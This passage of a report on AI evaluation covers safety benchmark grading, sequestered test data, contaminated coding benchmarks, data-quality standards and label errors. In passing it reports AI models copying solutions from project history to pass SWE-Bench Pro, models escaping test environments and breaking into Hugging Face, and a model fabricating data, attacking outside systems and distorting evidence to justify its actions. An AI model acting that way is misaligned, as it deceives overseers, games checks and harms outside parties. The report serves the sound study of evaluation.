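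An automatic evaluator, made up of several language models, labels each response as violating or not, and people check a small sample. MLCommons keeps the details of the evaluator secret as well, since a developer could otherwise use it as a filter and get a perfect score without having a safe system. The grade depends mainly on a ratio,

$$S^* = \frac{S_{\text{system}}}{S_{\text{reference}}}$$

where each $S$ is the percentage of violating responses. The reference is the worse score of the two best small open models, so that at least two widely available models earn a grade of Good or better.

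| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1 per cent violating responses |
| Very Good | $S^*$ of 0.5 or less |
| Good | $S^*$ between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | $S^*$ from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | $S^*$ of 3 or more |

A relative grade is easy to understand but easy to overrate. The grade boundaries in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* are 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 per cent, which implies a reference system that gave violating responses about 15.4 per cent of the time. On that scale, a system that fails on one prompt in five is graded "Good". A system's grade can also fall even if the system stays the same, because the reference will improve over time.

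The evaluator's mistakes affect grades more than the use of a ratio might suggest. Ghosh and colleagues designed the evaluator to miss as few violations as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. They expect this to affect grades much less, because the reference score has the same bias. But false alarms added to both scores push the ratio towards 1. Suppose a system's true violation rate is 1 per cent, the reference's is 2 per cent, and the evaluator catches every violation but also flags 5 per cent of safe responses. The measured rates are then 5.95 and 6.9 per cent, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.86 and the system's grade drops from Very Good to Good.

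The Excellent grade is even more sensitive to evaluator error. It allows only 12 violating responses among 12,000, so a flawless system would miss the grade if the evaluator wrongly flagged one safe response in 500.

#### Versions and results

The safety suite has since reached version 1.1. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the suite supports English and French, with a separate set of 24,000 prompts for each. In the English results, four systems earned Very Good and none earned Excellent. All the models date from 2024, so the grades are little help in choosing a chatbot in late 2026.

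Another weakness of voluntary testing is that providers can keep their systems out of the results. The French results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* include grades for three systems. They also list three others, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the inclusion requirements but whose providers prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. NVIDIA's own researchers had helped to build the benchmark. Readers can't tell whether the missing systems would have done badly, but companies that expect a poor grade have the most reason to stay out.

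MLCommons also tested 39 unnamed systems with a draft jailbreak benchmark that uses the same hazards and grades. No system earned a grade above Good under attack. The grade fell by one level for 29 systems, by two for six, and stayed the same for four. MLCommons reports that none of the 39 matched its own safety rating under attack, so the four whose grades didn't change evidently got worse without crossing a grade boundary. The benchmark also measures the size of the drop, which is more informative than a change of grade.

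Like HarmBench, AILuminate covers only chat. It tests only single exchanges and doesn't represent expert attackers. In a pilot study that Ghosh and colleagues describe, automatically rewriting a prompt raised its success rate from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps. According to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*, the organisation now has a group working on tests for agents.

### AITE: models tested on sequestered data

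NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which began in July 2026, uses sequestered test sets, which a trusted body holds and never shows to developers. NIST's road map (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits a task and an original dataset that nobody else can access, and learns how leading models perform on them. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data and metrics. NIST publishes the scores with their uncertainty.

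The arrangement suits organisations that own useful data but can't publish it. A hospital with unusual scans could find out which models read them best without building a testing laboratory or putting patients' images online. NIST protects both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

AITE started with three tests and results from one model. In all three tests, the model receives text and images and responds with text. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists them as follows.

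| Test | Number of trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots, tiny structures that hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in human genomes | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public-safety events in images | 3,000 | Detection cost |

NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases. The timing depends on capacity and interest. For now, NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results to carry over to new data and tasks.

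These scores measure how well a model performs a task, which is different from finding out how it fails. The detection cost is a good example. In its usual form, it is

$$C = c_m\,p\,P_m + c_f\,(1-p)\,P_f$$

where $p$ is how often an event occurs, $P_m$ is the share of events that the model misses, $P_f$ is the share of ordinary images that set off a false alarm, and $c_m$ and $c_f$ are the costs of each mistake. Suppose events appear in 1 image in 100 and a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. One model misses 10 per cent of events and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary images. Another misses 2 per cent and raises false alarms on 9 per cent. Both have a cost of about 0.099, yet a fire brigade would notice the difference immediately. Nor could it tell from either score whether the misses are spread evenly or include every fire at night.

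NIST describes the three tasks as basic or foundational abilities. They do not test resistance to attack, reward hacking or unauthorised actions, so AITE as launched covers only a small part of what the Commission asked for. It could cover more, because data providers choose the tasks. For example, an agency could submit 3,000 aerial photographs of vehicles under snow and ask for the miss rate. AITE's secrecy would be particularly useful there, because developers could otherwise collect similar photographs and fix only the cases in the test.

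### How a public benchmark lost its value

AITE's secrecy is a response to contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data. Its effect on a score is easy to estimate in a simple case. If a model's true success rate is $a$, and it has seen a share $c$ of the items and always gets those right, its expected score is

$$a + c(1-a)$$

A model that can really solve 60 per cent of tasks and has seen 30 per cent of them will score 72 per cent.

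The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of how well AI models write software. Each task comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and writes a fix. Hidden tests check that the fix works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 because the original SWE-bench contained vague bug reports and tests that rejected correct fixes.

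In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised others to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

#### Wrong answers in the key

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, or 82 tasks:

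- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One bug report described a single problem, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 7 had other flaws.

OpenAI deliberately audited hard tasks, so the 59.4 per cent figure isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. But even if the other 362 tasks were perfect, 16.4 per cent of the benchmark would be flawed. *SWE-bench Verified*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had previously estimated an error rate of 5 to 10 per cent. By autumn 2026, Epoch AI had labelled the benchmark "Flawed".

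Those errors also help explain why progress seemed to stall. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6 per cent. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, so flawed tasks may have caused most of the remaining failures. This is saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. It usually happens when models solve nearly every task, but wrong answers in the key make it happen sooner.

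#### Evidence of contamination

OpenAI first noticed contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. One task needed a parameter that wasn't explicitly requested in the bug report, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task to draw out details they could know only from training. Each model reproduced the original human fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

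This proves that the models had seen some of the material. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, but OpenAI used another model to check for that and had people review the examples it published. The evidence doesn't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. OpenAI says models were more likely to pass tasks they had seen, but it doesn't publish an adjusted score.

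#### The replacement

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation less than five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Software agents, with a final check by a researcher, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

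Meanwhile, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, which is surprisingly high for a benchmark with so many broken tasks. The engineers thought the main problem in about 69 of their 249 cases was a test too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A model that passed all of those and every task without a flagged fault would have 551 passes, but 80.3 per cent is 587. The best model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks flagged for misleading instructions, missing requirements or overly strict tests. It may have guessed well, or the reviewers may have been too harsh, but it may also have got some of the answers from somewhere other than the task.

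There is evidence for that last explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' saved history. Epoch AI blocks this on SWE-bench Verified by deleting the later history and cutting off network access. Secret data needs the same protection, because an agent that can get out of a test can also look for the answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* notes that AITE's launch followed reports of OpenAI models escaping their test environment and breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

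SWE-bench Verified also suggests that sharing a dataset is not enough to make results comparable. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for one of its models. These omissions probably matter little. But when Epoch AI upgraded the software that models use to work on the tasks and raised the models' limits, scores improved significantly. Testers who share a dataset therefore also need to share a procedure, or at least describe their own in full.

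### Training to the test, and the danger of publishing

Developers can raise a score without copying any answers. They might train a chatbot to refuse every question that mentions one of AILuminate's hazards, including a nurse's question about overdoses. MLCommons forbids this kind of tuning. It also forbids companies from advertising a grade for a system that differs from the one tested, and it can ban violators permanently.

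Every score reveals a little about a test, even if its items stay secret. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80 per cent, and submits them all to a hidden test of 500 items. The highest-scoring version will score about 3 points too high on average, purely by luck. If the developer keeps that version, makes 20 more and continues in this way, it gradually fits the model to the hidden items. The host should therefore limit the number of submissions, even if developers report every attempt.

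Publishing test items can also be dangerous, depending on what they contain. The question "How do I make a bomb?" contains no harmful information, which is why MLCommons could release 1,200 practice prompts. Anyone could copy a working jailbreak and use it, so MLCommons doesn't publish the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark. Publishing harmful answers that models have given would be more dangerous still, although researchers would find them very useful for checking an automatic judge.

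Test data can also harm the people it describes. A photograph of a face can identify someone even without a name, and a genome is just as hard to anonymize. If the shop published the emails on which its agent failed, it could leak its customers' addresses. It could write emails from invented customers instead, but these may lack the confusing details that caused the failures. AILuminate has a similar limitation because all its prompts are artificial.

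### What each remedy costs

McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed 26 benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users, along with 196 countermeasures. They found significant risks in all 26. They also point out that letting researchers download a benchmark's items helps science but shortens how long its scores can guide real decisions.

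Their scoring system rewards secrecy on this point. It assigns a risk of 0.8 to unlimited use of a benchmark, and AILuminate lowers that by about 0.6 by restricting use. WinoGrande, an older public benchmark, gets no reduction. The numbers are expert estimates, and five reviewers who scored the same benchmark agreed only moderately. Six of the eleven researchers had also worked on AILuminate, so its good marks need independent confirmation. The trade-off is still hard to dispute, and it differs from one remedy to another.

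| Remedy | What it guards against | Cost in openness | Cost in repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequestration | Training on the items | High: outsiders can't check questions or answers | High: only the host can rerun the test |
| Refreshed items | Old items that have leaked | Low, if the host publishes retired items | High: scores from different versions don't match |
| Generated variants | Memorised answers | Low: the host can publish the generator | Low, if the host records each version |
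| Canary strings | Accidental training | None | None |
| Access for vetted testers | Spread of dangerous or private items | Medium: others must trust the vetted testers | Low among vetted testers |

Canary strings are the easiest remedy to apply, but also the weakest. A canary string is a unique piece of text that the makers of a benchmark put in its files so that developers can find the files in their training data and remove them. This works only if developers filter for the string and if people who copy the questions elsewhere copy the string too. The string can also help reveal when the files were not removed, because a model that can complete it was probably trained on them.

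Sequestration gives the strongest protection if the host runs the model where the data is kept. If the host instead sends its questions to a company's servers, the company receives every hidden item. MLCommons tested some systems this way, so the secrecy of its official set depends partly on companies not keeping and using the prompts, though reserve prompts limit the damage if they do.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders could find faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public, but only the host and its data providers can check a secret answer key. The host should pay independent reviewers to examine a random sample and publish the error rate. If the reviewers found 10 wrong answers in a sample of 200, the error rate for the whole set would probably be between about 2 and 9 per cent, and readers would have reason to ignore a difference of 2 points between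 two models.

Refreshing the items makes it hard to compare this year's scores with last year's, but the host can run a few unchanged models on both versions. If their scores drop by 6 points, either the new items are harder or the models had learned the old ones. To tell which, the host should include a model whose training ended before the old items were published. If its score also drops by 6 points, the new items are harder.

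Generated variants are useful when a program can work out the right answer. For the shop's agent, a program could change the product, price and purchase date in a refund request and apply the refund rules to get the correct payment. The host could publish the program but keep the random number that selects each test's items secret until the test is over, then release it so that anyone can recreate the test. A model may still learn the general pattern of the requests. The method is much less useful when grading needs human judgement, such as deciding whether a reply to a suicidal user was acceptable.

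Dangerous items should be shared only with vetted testers, because the items are too risky to publish but their quality still needs to be checked. Vetting takes work, and somebody has to decide who qualifies. A small university group may have more trouble getting approval than a large company, even though sharing was supposed to help small testers.

A standard could combine these remedies by publishing enough worked examples of each failure to show testers what the requirement means, and using a larger hidden set for scores that affect contracts or approvals. After a year or so, the host would replace the hidden set and publish the old one, apart from dangerous or private items. Outsiders could then check the answers behind last year's scores, and developers could train on the old items without spoiling the current test.

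## Data quality: competing definitions and how they are measured

Outsiders who check a dataset need to agree on what makes data good. Data quality means fitness for a stated use, judged on measurable properties. For example, 10,000 photographs taken in Spain in July, with every vehicle marked correctly, would test the vehicle finder very well for Spanish summers but poorly for Norway in January. ISO 8000, a family of international standards on data quality, takes the same approach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that ISO 8000 defines quality as conformity to stated requirements, so the same data can satisfy one requirement and fail another. A buyer therefore can't check a seller's claim of "high-quality data" unless the seller names a use.

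### Training data and test data

Flawed training data causes failures. If a shop's clerks used to approve late returns by mistake, an AI agent trained on their decisions will probably approve them too. Scattered typing errors usually do less harm, because they don't all bias its decisions in the same direction.

Flawed test data misleads the tester without changing the agent. If the clerks' old decisions also serve as the answer key, an agent that learned their mistake gets full marks, which hides the failure, while an agent that applies the rules correctly loses points. The answer key should therefore come from a different source than the training labels, or someone who knows the rules should check it.

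Training and test sets also need different mixtures. A developer might fill a third of the training set with snowy photographs so that the vehicle finder has enough examples to learn from, even if only 2 per cent of photographs in use show snow. If the vehicle finder fails on 20 per cent of snowy photographs and 2 per cent of the rest, a test set with the training mixture would give a failure rate of 8 per cent, while the rate in use would be about 2.4 per cent.

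*Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), a proposal for embedded systems, calls for representative training data. It also rules out overlap between the test set and the validation set, which developers use to tune a system. Overlap would let them tune the system to test examples, which would have much the same effect as contamination.

### Three definitions

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of voluntary international standards on data for analytics and machine learning. Part 2, on measures, came out in November 2024. Its European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists 23 characteristics of data quality. Fourteen come from an older standard for data of all kinds. The other nine describe datasets as a whole and include balance, diversity and representativeness (Natale, *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2024).

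Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used in high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the wording as of 27 July 2026. For the system's intended purpose, training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. If developers build a system without training a model, these rules cover only the test data.

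In May 2026, the European standards body ETSI published *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics*, a technical report that defines 18 metrics and gives a formula and an example for each. The report has no binding requirements, though ETSI recommends turning it into a formal specification. In a September report on the metrics, *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, Markovic (2026) sorts them into four groups: basic soundness, usability, fairness and privacy.

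| | ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Article 10 | ETSI's metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary standard | Law for high-risk systems | Technical report |
| Errors | Accurate values as a share of those that need to be accurate | As few as possible | Share of values that match a trusted reference |
| Representativeness | A ratio that needs expert judgement | Enough for the intended purpose | Share of categories present, and a ratio of outcomes between groups |
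| Privacy | Identifiability | Original purpose of collecting personal data | Anonymity and confidentiality |
| Pass mark | Each organisation decides | No number | A few cut-offs in examples |

### What ETSI's tests found

ETSI tried its metrics on two public datasets. One, from NASA, contains 20,631 records of simulated sensor readings for 100 jet engines. No values were missing, and the data scored 100 per cent for integrity, which is the average of completeness, accuracy and consistency. Because integrity is an average, a dataset with 30 per cent of its values wrong could still score 90 per cent.

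The other dataset, UCI Adult, comes from the 1994 US census. Researchers use it to train programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. It did badly on two measures of privacy, anonymity and confidentiality. ETSI measured anonymity by the size $k$ of the smallest group of people who share the same age, race, sex and country. An outsider who knows those four details about someone in that group can pick out the right record with probability $1/k$. Here $k$ was 1, so the risk was 100 per cent. The confidentiality score was 0 per cent, because all the fields were in plain text. That score means little for a dataset published for research, since researchers couldn't use it if it were encrypted.

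On gender, ETSI divided the share of women with high incomes by the share of men:

$$\frac{10.9\%}{30.6\%} \approx 0.36$$

A ratio below 0.8 often counts as evidence of bias. ETSI calls this metric "representation bias", but the ratio does not depend on how many women are in the data. Women account for 10,771 of the 32,561 records, or 33 per cent. Copying every woman's record would double the number of women but leave the ratio at 0.36, while a dataset with 99 men for every woman could score a perfect 1. The gap may also accurately reflect 1994 incomes. A bank that trained a loan program on the data might treat women unfairly, but a historian of pay would want the gap left in.

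ETSI's coverage metric is the share of required categories that appear in the data. The census data scored 100 per cent because it includes all five race categories, and it would have scored the same with only one person in each.

The "representativeness ratio" in ISO/IEC 5259-2 is different again. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics*, put it among the measures that software can't calculate by itself, because an expert has to supply a judgement. Article 10 leaves that judgement to whoever must show that the data suits its purpose. One way to put a number on it is to compare each group's share of the dataset, $p_i$, with its share of the people the system will serve, $q_i$:

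$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If half of those people are women, the census data scores 0.83. If the system is for an industry in which a third of the workers are women, the data scores almost 1. So the same records can score 100 per cent, 0.36, 0.83 or nearly 1, depending on the definition of quality and the system's use.

*The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (2024) includes class balance under representativeness, meaning that the outcomes to be predicted should be about equally common in the data. If a disease affects 1 patient in 100, half the patients in a balanced dataset would still have it. This is useful for training, but it makes the disease far more common in the dataset than in a clinic.

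### What the formulas leave open

Most of the ISO measures have the form

$$X = \frac{A}{B}$$

where $B$ is the number of things that should meet a requirement and $A$ is the number that do. Completeness looks like the easiest case, but the result depends on what testers count. ETSI found that 99.1 per cent of the cells in the census table had a value. The gaps affect between 1,843 and 4,262 people, depending on how often they fall in the same record, so only 87 to 94 per cent of the records are complete. In a table of hospital data that Jung and colleagues used, 98.7 per cent of cells were filled but only 83.3 per cent of rows. A supplier can quote either figure as "completeness".

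Accuracy is harder to measure. Jung and colleagues say that people hardly use the ISO measures because the standards don't explain how to carry them out. One measure divides the number of "syntactically accurate" values by the number that need to be, but the standard doesn't define how to tell whether a value is accurate. They filled in such gaps for 20 measures and released the result as free software. Where a measure depends on what normal values look like, the software can learn this from a clean reference dataset.

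In a test that deliberately damaged the hospital data, replacing half of the values with others from the same column lowered the syntactic accuracy score by only 0.004, because every wrong value was still a valid entry. A score based on a language model's judgement of whether each value was true fell by 0.567. Another ISO measure, which treats repeated values as a sign of inconsistency, rose by 0.376 when typing errors were added, because a misspelt word is usually unique. That measure suits a column of ID numbers but not one of city names, and a tester who applied it to every column would conclude that typing errors improve the data.

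ETSI's test of label quality has a similar weakness. Its formula compares labels with a gold standard of expert-confirmed answers, but the census data has none. ETSI instead checked the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000, found that all of them were labelled high-income, and reported label quality of 100 per cent. Those labels are the easiest in the dataset to get right, and they make up less than half a per cent of it.

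### Agreement between labellers

When no gold standard exists, testers often have two people label the same items and measure how often they agree. The raw agreement rate can make the labellers seem more reliable than they are. Suppose two people sort chatbot replies into safe and unsafe, each marks 90 per cent as safe, and they agree on 90 per cent of the replies. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "safe" for 81 per cent of the replies and "unsafe" for 1 per cent, so they would have agreed on 82 per cent by chance.

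Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.44$$

Kappa measures agreement between labellers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If two labellers each mark ten out of 100 replies as unsafe, but only five of those replies are the same, they agree on 90 per cent of the replies but have a kappa of 0.44. The replies marked unsafe are the ones that matter in a safety test, so kappa describes the labels better than the percentage does.

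Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If each labeller had marked half of the replies as safe, the same 90 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. If a standard required a kappa of at least 0.6, it would be much harder to meet for rare failures than for common ones. Reports should therefore include the full table of who marked what. Agreement also does not prove that labels are right, because two people who follow the same mistaken instructions can agree perfectly.

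### Errors in the answer key

If a share $e$ of the answers in the key is wrong, a system that is always right scores only $1-e$. For example, if the key is wrong on 60 of 1,000 questions, that system scores 94%. A less accurate system can score higher by giving the same wrong answers as the key, and this can reverse a ranking.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 940 sound questions | 890 | 875 |
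| Answers that match a mistake in the key | 5 | 30 |
| Reported score | 895 | 905 |

System B scores higher, although A does better on the sound questions and repeats fewer of the errors in the answer key. Each faulty question can take a point from the better system and give one to the worse, so a reported lead is safe from this effect only if it is larger than $2e$, in this case 12 percentage points.

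*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3 per cent of labels were wrong on average in ten common test sets, and at least 6 per cent in ImageNet's validation set. A program flagged suspicious labels and people checked them. The paper found that, on the mislabelled items, larger models did better than smaller ones when scored against the original labels but worse when scored against the corrected ones. It also calculated that slightly more label errors would have led developers to choose the wrong model.

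Researchers have since relabelled all of ImageNet's validation set and found a higher error rate. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) puts it at 11.1 per cent. An earlier relabelling implies 15.7 per cent, and the two agree on whether a label is right for only 86 per cent of the images. If the 11.1 per cent estimate is right, a perfect classifier would score at most 88.9 per cent. Published classifiers have scored above 90 per cent, so on that estimate they must be reproducing some of the wrong labels.

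When models do too well on a benchmark, its makers often keep only the items that the models get wrong. Guo tested this kind of filter using 66 of the study's 103 classifiers. Of the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 got wrong, 61 per cent had a wrong label. About a fifth of the mislabelled images passed through the filter, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of the correctly labelled ones. Guo studied images, but red-team exercises filter test items in a similar way, because the team keeps what made the system fail. A set of failure cases therefore probably contains a higher share of wrong labels than the material it came from, so people should check it after filtering as well as before.

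#### Two audits of one benchmark

The effect on rankings can be large. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited benchmarks in which an AI agent turns a question into a database query. They found errors in 52.8 per cent of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and in 62.8 per cent of those they could check in another benchmark. In one example, the makers had swapped latitude and longitude, and in another they had counted kindergarten children among pupils in grades 1 to 12.

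Jin and Zhu then took 100 random examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them and tested 16 agents again. An agent called CHESS rose from 62 to 81 per cent and from seventh place to joint first, while the former leader fell to seventh. Some of this movement came from clearer questions, because Jin and Zhu rewrote 19 questions as well as fixing answers. With only 100 examples, small differences between agents are partly luck, but a rise of 19 points on the same examples is too large to put down to luck.

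A second audit, *SALUS* (2026), found errors in 68 of 200 random tasks from the same development set, or 34 per cent. If both audits had used the same definition of an error, a gap this wide (34 against 48 per cent) would arise by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions as errors, which may explain part of the difference. Two laboratories need to agree on what counts as an error before they can compare error rates for a dataset.

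BIRD's maintainers revised the benchmark in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 errors that *SALUS* confirmed remained. Errors also spread because people copy labels from old benchmarks into new ones without rechecking them, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) points out.

Benchmarks can have problems besides wrong answers. *BenchMarker* (2026) examined flaws in multiple-choice questions across 12 benchmarks and ten models. Removing badly written questions moved models by up to two places in the rankings, while removing contaminated questions didn't change the order.

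### Web-scale and generated data

The measures described so far work best on a table with known columns and a trusted reference. A language model's training data may be billions of web pages, which have neither. Nobody can count the values missing from the web, and no trusted reference exists for a forum post that is part joke and part advice. It is also unclear which population the pages should represent, since the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all its uses in advance.

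A small random sample can measure common defects even in a very large collection. A sample of 1,000 pages gives the share of pages in English to within about 3 percentage points, whether the collection has a million pages or a trillion. Natale notes that the ISO measures are mostly deterministic and suggests adding statistical methods, which would help with large collections.

Sampling fails for rare defects, so a random audit would probably miss a small number of poisoned records. Duplicates are even harder to find by sampling. If a page has exactly one duplicate among a billion pages, a random sample of a million pages has a one-in-a-million chance of including both. To find duplicates, a developer has to compare the whole collection, usually by computing a short fingerprint for each page.

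Generated data, by contrast, does well on the easy measures, because a program doesn't leave blanks or mistype dates. The engine data that scored 100 per cent came from a simulation, and ETSI describes a perfect score as typical of good simulated data. "Accuracy" is harder to apply, since no real engine or customer exists to compare the record with. If one language model writes the test questions and the answer key, related models may share its mistakes and be marked correct for them. Two copies of that model would also agree almost perfectly, so a high kappa would mean very little. Testers still need people to check a sample, or answers that a program can work out from fixed rules.

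### What documentation can supply

Some facts about a dataset can't be recovered from the data, such as who labelled it, what instructions they had and which records were removed. Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, record these facts as answers to a standard set of questions. The questions cover why the dataset was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, which uses suit it and who maintains it. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to address many of the same subjects, including the origin of the data, how it was labelled, what it is supposed to measure and what is missing.

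ETSI's engine test shows what can go wrong without good documentation. The file that comes with the NASA data is unclear about the units of some sensors. ETSI gives the normal range of what appears to be the same temperature sensor as 640 to 645 degrees Celsius in one place and 640 to 645 degrees Rankine (about 82 to 85 degrees Celsius) in another. The readings pass the range check either way, so no score would reveal the mistake.

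However, a datasheet is useful only if it is specific. "Experts checked the labels" could mean that two people read everything or that one person glanced at a page. For a shared set of failure cases, the sheet should give the number of items for each condition, the labellers' full agreement table, the error rate in a sample that somebody else has checked, and a list of known mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a difficult exam for AI models, keeps disputed questions in a separate set, which is more honest than forcing an answer.

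### Thresholds or disclosure

People disagree about whether a standard should set minimum scores or only require suppliers to publish their scores. A fixed number is easier to enforce than a duty to reduce errors as far as possible. An inspector can check whether more than 2 per cent of labels are wrong, but could argue for months about whether a company could have done more. The EU's first draft of Article 10, in 2021, in effect allowed no errors, since it called for data "free of errors and complete". Critics objected that this was unrealistic, as ImageNet's record suggests, and the final law is softer.

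Data quality is hard to express as a single number because it depends on how the data is used. An answer key with 2 per cent of its answers wrong can separate a system that scores 60 per cent from one that scores 80 per cent, but it can't reliably separate 97 from 98.

People may also respond to a threshold by improving the score instead of the data. The owner of the census dataset could raise its completeness to 100 per cent by deleting everyone with a missing value, which would remove at least 1,843 people. If those who declined to state their occupation differ from the rest, the dataset would become less representative as its score improved.

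Existing documents tend to rely on disclosure. According to the AI Standards Hub, organisations can select the ISO/IEC 5259-2 measures that suit their requirements, and ETSI expects data owners to test their own datasets and report the results. A weakness of this approach is that the owner of the census data could report 100 per cent for coverage and leave out the 0.36.

A standard could avoid most of these problems by specifying which measures all suppliers must report and how to calculate them. People who know how the data will be used would then set the pass marks. If the shop wants to detect a difference of 2 points between two agents, it can require a refund answer key with fewer than 1 per cent of its answers wrong. A few limits could apply to everyone, such as a ban on overlap between training and test items. Good data doesn't guarantee a good system, and the Spanish data protection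 authority, AEPD, says that organisations also need objective measures of the results.

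## Environment fidelity: how realistic training and testing must be

Even a dataset with no wrong answers can mislead a tester if the test conditions differ from the conditions of use. Environment fidelity is how closely a training or test environment matches the conditions of use in the respects that affect the system's behaviour. A realistic appearance doesn't guarantee fidelity and isn't always necessary for it. Simulated fog that looks crude to a person can be good enough to test the vehicle finder if it hides vehicles as much as real fog does. For the shop's customer-service agent, the design of a simulated web page hardly matters, but the simulated customers need to be as vague and impatient as real ones.

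For a given failure $F$, the gap between test and use is

$$G = \big|P_{\text{use}}(F) - P_{\text{test}}(F)\big|$$

Testers seldom know $P_{\text{use}}$ in advance, since they run the test to estimate it. But they can change one feature of the environment at a time and see whether the system behaves differently. The features that matter may surprise them. For example, an image classifier can detect compression marks that no person would notice.

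### Training environments and test environments

Flaws in a training environment, such as a simulator or a set of graded tasks, can teach a system the wrong behaviour, and flaws in a test environment can hide that behaviour. The same is true of training and test data. Suppose a shop trains and tests its returns agent on the same simulated customers, who always give the right delivery date. The agent learns not to look the date up and passes the test, but it refunds late returns when real customers misremember their dates.

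Anthropic found flaws of both kinds in September 2026, when it investigated why some of its models had attacked real outside systems during security tests. Some of the training tasks for one model, Claude Mythos 5, were faulty, and the intended solution wasn't available. The model sometimes tried to finish anyway, for example by making up data, and justified this by saying, correctly, that the website was fake. Many training environments are simulations, and Anthropic suspects that models learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The behaviour appeared in only about 0.025 per cent of the model's training episodes and became rarer as training went on, so it may not explain the attacks, for which Anthropic found no definite cause.

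Training environments can also teach a model restraint. Anthropic built some tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and later called the omission a mistake. In simulated tests, another model scored how far Mythos 5 distorted the evidence to justify its actions, from 1 (best) to 10. The final version averaged about 4.1, while a version trained from the same intermediate point with a wider set of such tasks averaged about 2.8. The comparison covers only 12 scenarios, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

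Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem. None of them included a security exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was simulated and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

### Correcting for the wrong mix of conditions

Some mismatches need only arithmetic. Suppose the vehicle finder is wrong on 1 per cent of photographs in clear weather and 20 per cent in fog. A test set with 10 per cent fog reports an error rate of

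$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%$$

If 40 per cent of the photographs in use are foggy, the rate becomes

$$0.6 \times 1\% + 0.4 \times 20\% = 8.6\%$$

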